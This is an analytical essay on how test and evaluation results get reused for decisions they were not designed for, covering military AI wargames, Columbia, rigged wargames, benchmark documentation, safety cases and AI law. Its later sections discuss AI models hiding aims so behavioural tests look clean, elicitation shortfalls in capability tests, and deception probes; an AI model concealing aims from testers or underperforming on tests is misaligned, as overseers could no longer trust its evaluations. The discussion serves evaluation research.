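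*WARBENCH* (2026) says that evaluators of military language-model systems rely mostly on measures of tactical success. It warns that a model tuned to maximise enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat old mistakes about wars of attrition, and argues for testing whether models stay within legal and ethical limits. A plan that wins a simulated battle by shelling a town could score well on tactical success but fail a test of those limits. General benchmarks provide even weaker evidence for decisions on military use, since even a reliable ranking of models does not show that the best one is fit for use in a headquarters.

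Outsiders cannot easily judge how much weight armies give to such evidence. Tong Zhao of Princeton University told Jacobs that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that it is uncertain how far they use it to support real military decisions. He expects the temptation to rely on it for those decisions to be strongest when time is very short. Payne's deadline games suggest that a model's behaviour may also change most then.

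The crisis studies can also mislead people into trusting models. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on more actions than the newer models did, but was also more likely than they were to fire on Chinese vessels. A count of matching actions gives opening fire the same weight as any other action. A high count also doesn't prove that a model gives good advice, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action.

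Claude never recommended nuclear use in 76 crisis scenarios, but this does not prove that it is a safe adviser. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real crises, Claude might still recommend nuclear use in up to 3.9 per cent of crises, at 95 per cent confidence. Claude was also among the least forceful models in a crisis, but that restraint did not carry over to arms control, where it refused to cooperate more often than five of the other seven models.

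Using models to explore a crisis requires fewer assumptions than using them as advisers. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that models are valuable for mapping possible routes of escalation and should not be judged on whether they predict outcomes. Planners can check whether a suggested route is possible without knowing how likely it is, as they can with a surprising move in an ordinary wargame. Replacing human players entirely would still be unwise. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, simulated pacifists and sociopaths acted alike, so a staff that relied on simulated players might miss routes that only an unusual leader would take. Newer models may play such leaders better, which a staff could check by repeating the comparison before using them.

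## How results come to be moved, and rules that tie them to a decision

Few of the people in these cases meant to mislead anyone. NASA's engineers had a week to judge the damage to Columbia's wing and used the formula they had. Joint Forces Command had paid for a huge exercise and wanted to report what it had learned. A rule against dishonesty would not have stopped either, so a useful rule has to work for people who are sincere and short of time.

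### The price of a new test

Running a test that fits the decision usually takes much more time and money than reusing an existing result. The trial of AI help for laboratory novices, for example, offered its participants a total of nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time, and the models it tested were no longer the newest when the results came out.

Wargames are cheaper but still hard to arrange. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the views of 17 specialists who met that October to discuss what makes military games useful. They said that games need more preparation than stakeholders will make time for, and that the right experts are scarce. They also listed "mission creep", in which stakeholders demand more from a game than its designers built it to support, among the barriers to a good game. If another game is hard to arrange, people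 will try to use the one they have to answer new questions.

This can be sensible. Suppose the haulage firm could test its brake pads on a wet mountain road for £30,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the pads are unsafe there, and using them would then cost £2 million, a test that is sure to find the fault saves £100,000 on average and is worth buying. If the chance is 1 per cent, the test saves only £20,000, which is less than its price. But this calculation holds only if the same person pays for both tests and crashes. A manager whose department pays for tests, while an insurer pays for crashes, saves £30,000 by skipping the test, however likely the pads are to be unsafe.

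### What a summary leaves out

Decision-makers mostly see a result after other people have shortened it. Downes-Martin and colleagues say that stakeholders rarely read a wargame's full report and prefer the "hot wash", a quick briefing soon after play, which the group considered analytically invalid. Columbia's managers also relied on a briefing, which did not mention that Crater's tests had stopped at 3 cubic inches.

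If a caveat has an 80 per cent chance of being kept each time someone summarises a report, it will still be there after three summaries about half the time. The score is nearly always kept, because it is short and is what people want to know.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much information accompanies published AI scores, using about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. To repeat a test, someone needs at least the settings for the randomness and maximum length of the model's answers and, if the test is of an agent, the agent's plan and limits as well. At least one of these items was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

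Missing details can hide large disagreements. A reader who sees one score cannot tell whether another tester got a very different one. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the same set of mathematics problems ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same model and measure, their scores differed by more than five points. Some of these disagreements may not be real, because the software that matched benchmark names across sources was right only 77 per cent of the time in a check.

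People are least likely to drop a caveat when it is part of the claim itself. Anyone who shortens "The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when given doctors' descriptions" to "95 per cent accurate" has to remove the caveat deliberately.

### Sponsors who need a particular answer

The organisation that pays for an evaluation often has a programme to defend. Downes-Martin and colleagues split into two teams to study this. One listed the features of wargames that had served decision-makers well, and the other worked out how to rig a wargame. The group called rigged games "malign" and defined them as games that look valid but lead a decision-maker into a poor decision.

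The second team's methods included stating the objectives so vaguely that nobody could notice a bias, and limiting the game's scope to exclude awkward alternatives. For example, a game about choosing missile targets might leave out cyber attacks. The designers could also appoint advocates of a concept as umpires, or keep the decision-maker away until the final briefing. The team noted that colleagues may pressure a sponsor to prove that the concept is valuable.

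These are experts' ideas about what a cheat could do, and the group did not measure how often anyone does it. Finding one of these features also does not prove bad intent. The controllers of Millennium Challenge kept important enemy actions out of play, which is on the list, but some of their reasons were practical, such as a shortage of staff at night. Downes-Martin and colleagues accept that many people who distort a game believe they are right. They borrow three risk factors from research on scientific fraud, all of them common in wargaming: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their experiments exactly.

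Their main remedy is an independent review board with the power to reject a game's assumptions. They also want sponsors to play for Red, the enemy side, and never to act as umpires. Trying to defeat the concept will teach sponsors more about its weaknesses than only watching it win.

However, the group's own definition of validity weakens the remedy, because one of its four conditions is that the sponsor accepts the game as valid. This makes some sense if the aim is to get people to use the results, but it lets the person with the strongest interest in the answer help decide whether the game is valid. The remedy is also limited because the review board would examine only the game and its report, and would have no say when another office cited the result five years later.

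### Developers as their own examiners

An AI developer usually runs and interprets many of the tests that could delay its own product. Anthropic, for instance, surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6 and followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Using outside testers does not fully solve the problem, because they may lack the information they need.

The operator of a fleet of automated cars has the mileage, the logs and the details of each failure, but it also chooses how to define an event and what to compare its cars with. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence. They recommend keeping the operator involved, publishing the definitions and methods, and giving outside analysts controlled access so they can repeat the work.

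Data from Reuel and colleagues suggest that outsiders often test AI models but that results are rarely checked. For GPT-5, 87 per cent of the results came from someone other than OpenAI. But for 98.2 per cent of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could compare two results to find errors. Developers also disclosed less about their methods than outsiders did. In 180 cases where both had reported, outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and developers disclosed none.

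Only 0.8 per cent of results on safety benchmarks came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1 per cent on agent benchmarks. This is reassuring about public benchmarks, but not about the danger tests used to decide releases, because developers run many of those tests on unreleased models with private tasks.

### Records kept for a regulator

Some results move because a public authority has gathered them in one place, where they look like a ranking, as with California's disengagement reports. Lin and colleagues point out that these reports have left out tests in simulation, on private roads and, in some cases, outside California. A company that does its hardest testing elsewhere may therefore look safer. The federal crash records can contain several reports of one crash, and some companies are better able than others to learn that a crash has happened.

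People care most about fatal crashes, but these are so rare that even a perfect record would take a long time to show that a self-driving fleet has them no more often than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. Human drivers would be expected to have 0.07 fatal crashes over the 7.14 million miles in the Waymo study, so a record with none would be almost no evidence either way.

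Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must be true before anyone uses operating data to compare systems. It starts from the claim and works back to the data. The table applies its requirements to a claim that one company's cars are safer than another's:

| What the contract specifies | For the two companies' cars |
|---|---|
| The ability in question and the event that represents it | Avoiding crashes that injure someone, not avoiding takeovers by a human driver |
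| The opportunities for that event | Miles driven with no human driver |
| The conditions the claim covers | The same cities, types of road and weather |
| How events enter the record | One definition of an injury crash, and equal ability to detect one |
| Who controls the data and the comparison | Published methods, and access for an outside analyst |

The contract is most useful if companies and regulators agree on it before deployment, because unrecorded mileage can't be recovered later. Its weakness is that whoever writes it has to foresee the claims people will want to make. Lin and colleagues have also only proposed the contract, and have not tried it on a real system.

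### Accreditation for one use

US defence rules already tie some evaluations to a purpose. Before relying on a simulation, a military organisation verifies that the program does what its designers specified, then validates it by checking how accurately it represents the real world for the intended use. Finally, an official accredits it for that use. The organisation needs to state the purpose and the errors it can tolerate at the start, because without them it cannot judge whether the model is accurate enough.

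Under such a system, NASA might have accredited Crater for screening small debris on launch day. Using it on a 1,200-cubic-inch block of foam would have required a new finding, and the official responsible would have had to ask whether anyone had tested the formula at that size. The official could still have allowed a limited use, such as deciding whether to photograph the wing.

Accreditation becomes a formality if the stated purpose is too broad. A finding that a combat model is acceptable for "force planning" would cover almost any decision about what to buy. The accrediting official may also need the study next month and have no other model, so refusing would leave no analysis at all. The paperwork from the last study can then be reused for a new one with only the dates changed.

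A finding can also go out of date while the program stays the same, as happened with the Naval War College's old rule about aircraft at night. Accreditation therefore needs an expiry date, or a list of changes in the world that would cancel it.

Accreditation covers less of a wargame than of a simulation, because an official can accredit the model that calculates whether a missile hits but not the judgement of the players who fired it. Accreditation also applies only to the people who run the model, so an official in another department can quote its output in a speech without anyone's approval.

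### Forms with a space for the purpose

AI researchers have designed standard forms to make a test's limits easier to find. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a 27-item questionnaire for the makers of an evaluation. One question is about the evaluation's purpose, which may be to develop a model, select one, decide whether to deploy it or do research. Bordes and colleagues explain that these purposes call for different designs. For example, developers want fast tests that help them find faults, while people deciding on deployment need tests that cover rare but serious failures.

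They filled in the form for three well-known benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Purpose | Examples of unsuitable uses |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (recognising objects in photographs) | Research; selecting a model | Medical images; judging fairness |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | Research | Judging the quality of code for real products; designing complex systems |
| MT-Bench (holding a conversation) | Research | Assessing safety; testing expert knowledge |

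A manager who wanted to cite MT-Bench as evidence that a chatbot was safe could quickly find the warning. But the form has no separate question about unsuitable uses, and the warnings come at the end of a list of known limitations, so a busy maker could leave them out. Makers also can't list every bad use in advance. Crater's developers would probably not have thought to warn against using it for a block of foam they believed could never hit the shuttle. A statement of what they had tested would have been more useful than a list of prohibitions.

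The cards that Reuel and colleagues publish have a separate field for uses outside a benchmark's scope, alongside fields for its goal, audience and limitations. Software gathers most of the information from existing papers and databases, so that benchmark makers don't have to fill in another form. A summary view for policymakers briefly states what the benchmark measures, who it is for and its main caveat. This helps keep caveats from being lost, although a benchmark may have more than one that matters.

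Neither form has a field for the decision that someone wants to base on the result. The makers rarely know what that decision will be, so the user would have to add a page naming it and the linking assumptions it needs.

Reuel and colleagues describe benchmark documentation as thin, reporting that the median benchmark had only three of its 28 fields filled (10.7 per cent). The software had produced descriptive cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with cards were 93 per cent complete and the rest 11 per cent. The benchmarks without cards may well have worse documentation, but the median mostly reflects how many cards had been produced, not how much benchmark makers write down.

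A completed card does not prove that a test is good. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as evidence of quality. For this reason they give no grades or pass marks, but they concede that they cannot fully prevent this misreading.

### Fixing the pass mark and its consequence first

A stronger rule is to write down, before the test, what result would lead to what action. A hospital considering a chatbot could decide to offer it only if patients who use it choose the right action at least five percentage points more often than patients who do not. Suppose the trial then finds no difference, but the chatbot names conditions very well. Staff who like the product cannot quietly switch to that measure, because everyone can see which one the hospital chose.

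The rule also shows when a test cannot affect the decision. If the managers cannot name a result that would make them reject the chatbot, they can skip the trial and save the money.

Registering a plan in advance seems to be rare for AI benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues include a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for every benchmark. The field is part of a new platform, so some plans may exist without being linked there.

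A threshold fixed in advance can still be wrong. Anthropic changed its danger threshold in the virus trial after taking expert advice. Forbidding such changes would force developers to use a threshold they no longer think is right. A better rule is to publish the old threshold, the new one and the result under each, so that readers can see whether the change affected the decision.

Whoever sets the standard for passing a test may have an interest in how strict it is. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that an outside tester or another independent body set a minimum standard for each test. The developer and tester could agree on a stricter standard but not a looser one, and the tester would publish the outcome whether the model passed or failed.

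If a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities would delay a release by months, the developer benefits if the test fails to bring out the model's full ability. A fixed pass mark therefore needs a rule about how testers try to bring out that ability, such as a minimum number of attempts and a requirement to use the best available tools.

### Safety cases

A pass mark works for a single measurement, but most release decisions rest on several kinds of evidence. A safety case combines these into one argument. It begins with a claim, for example that releasing a model will not help novices make a toxin. The author divides this into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and explains why the evidence supports it. Because the assumptions linking the evidence to the claims are written down, critics can challenge each one separately.

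METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was close to a safety case in form. It stated its 20-hour bound, so once a model had passed it, later readers could see which step in its argument failed. A reader who kept only the conclusion that the risk was low would have had no such warning.

A written assumption can still be false, and a diagram can show a guess in the same kind of box as a measured result. The author may also leave out a route to harm because nobody thought of it, just as Kane missed an assumption about how his algebra test added up its marks. The author usually works for the developer, so someone with time and authority has to look for the faults.

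Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support a claim of that strength. METR's conclusion about Codex-Max is fragile by the first criterion because, as METR said, it relied on private information from OpenAI. A fragile claim may still be true, and the label is useful because it separates doubts about whether a claim is true from doubts about whether outsiders could check it.

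### What laws accept as proof

Legislators can require companies to collect information they would not otherwise collect. Without California's rules, for example, outsiders would know much less about how companies test automated cars. But a law can also give a weak measure official standing, and people may then use it to answer a question it was never meant to settle.

The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks as one indicator of systemic risk. This is reasonable if officials treat a high score as a reason to examine a model more closely, but a low score is a poor reason to stop examining it, because the developer may not have tried to get the model's best performance.

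Seth and Sankarapu find a different kind of gap in Article 14, which requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be. A company could supply a coloured map of the parts of an image that influenced the model and claim to comply, even if the map did not explain the decision.

They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compared the access each seems to assume with the access outside testers have. They conclude that governments increasingly want assurance that a model has no hidden aims, but testers can mostly observe only what it does. Their sharpest example is California's SB-53 law, which kept the concern with catastrophic risk from an earlier bill, SB-1047, but dropped the requirement for outside checks.

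Their ratings are less well supported than the general point. By their own rule, a law passes if testers already have the access its evidence assumes. They list the Council of Europe's convention on AI as assuming only observation of behaviour, which testers can do, yet rate it as only partly checkable. They evidently based the rating on how strong a claim they read into the text. They also checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal wording.

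Their central argument is that a model that hides an aim during a test produces the same results as a model without that aim. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so no number of clean tests changes the probability that the model has the aim. This holds only if the model hides the aim almost perfectly, so behavioural tests can still rule out careless concealment. For example, 299 clean trials are strong evidence against an aim that would show in 1 trial in 100. If it would show in only 1 in 10,000, the same trials lower a prior probability of 10 per cent only to 9.7 per cent.

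Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of an ability. They want laws to separate these claims from claims that a hidden property is absent, and to specify what each kind of evidence can establish. That would take little effort and make it harder for a company to cite a good test score as proof of good intentions.

They also want testers to look inside the model. Under their proposed trial scheme, a developer would provide a probe, a simple program that reads a property from the model's internal activity. The developer would also show which parts of the model produce the behaviour in question, and whether those parts appeared during safety training. An outside tester would reproduce all three results on secure computers. Earlier studies are somewhat encouraging. In one, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers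 while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

The scheme has its own reuse problem. Its example claim is that a model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Testers can already check this by asking the model, so success there would not show that the method can find a hidden aim. The probe's required accuracy, 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, comes from the study of deceptive answers, not from a study of refusals. Seth and Sankarapu admit that the full method is not yet practical for the largest models.

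Checks on tests can fail too. A common way to check whether a benchmark measures what it should is to alter the test and see how scores change. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) found that details of the auditors' software could produce the conclusion of such an audit without readers being able to tell. When Li, Fan and Zhuang applied a six-point check to their own audit of two models on five benchmarks, none of the results qualified as confirmation. The study is small, but it is a reason for regulators to ask for an auditor's code and records as well as the verdict.

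A better trial of internal evidence would use models in which researchers had planted hidden aims, so that testers could count how many they found. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind contest of this kind, in which teams with tools for looking inside the model did much better than a team without access to the data. The result is encouraging, but the losing team may have done worse as much for lack of the data as for lack of the tools. Applying such a result to a model on sale would also require assuming that an aim that arises by accident in training resembles a planted one inside the model.
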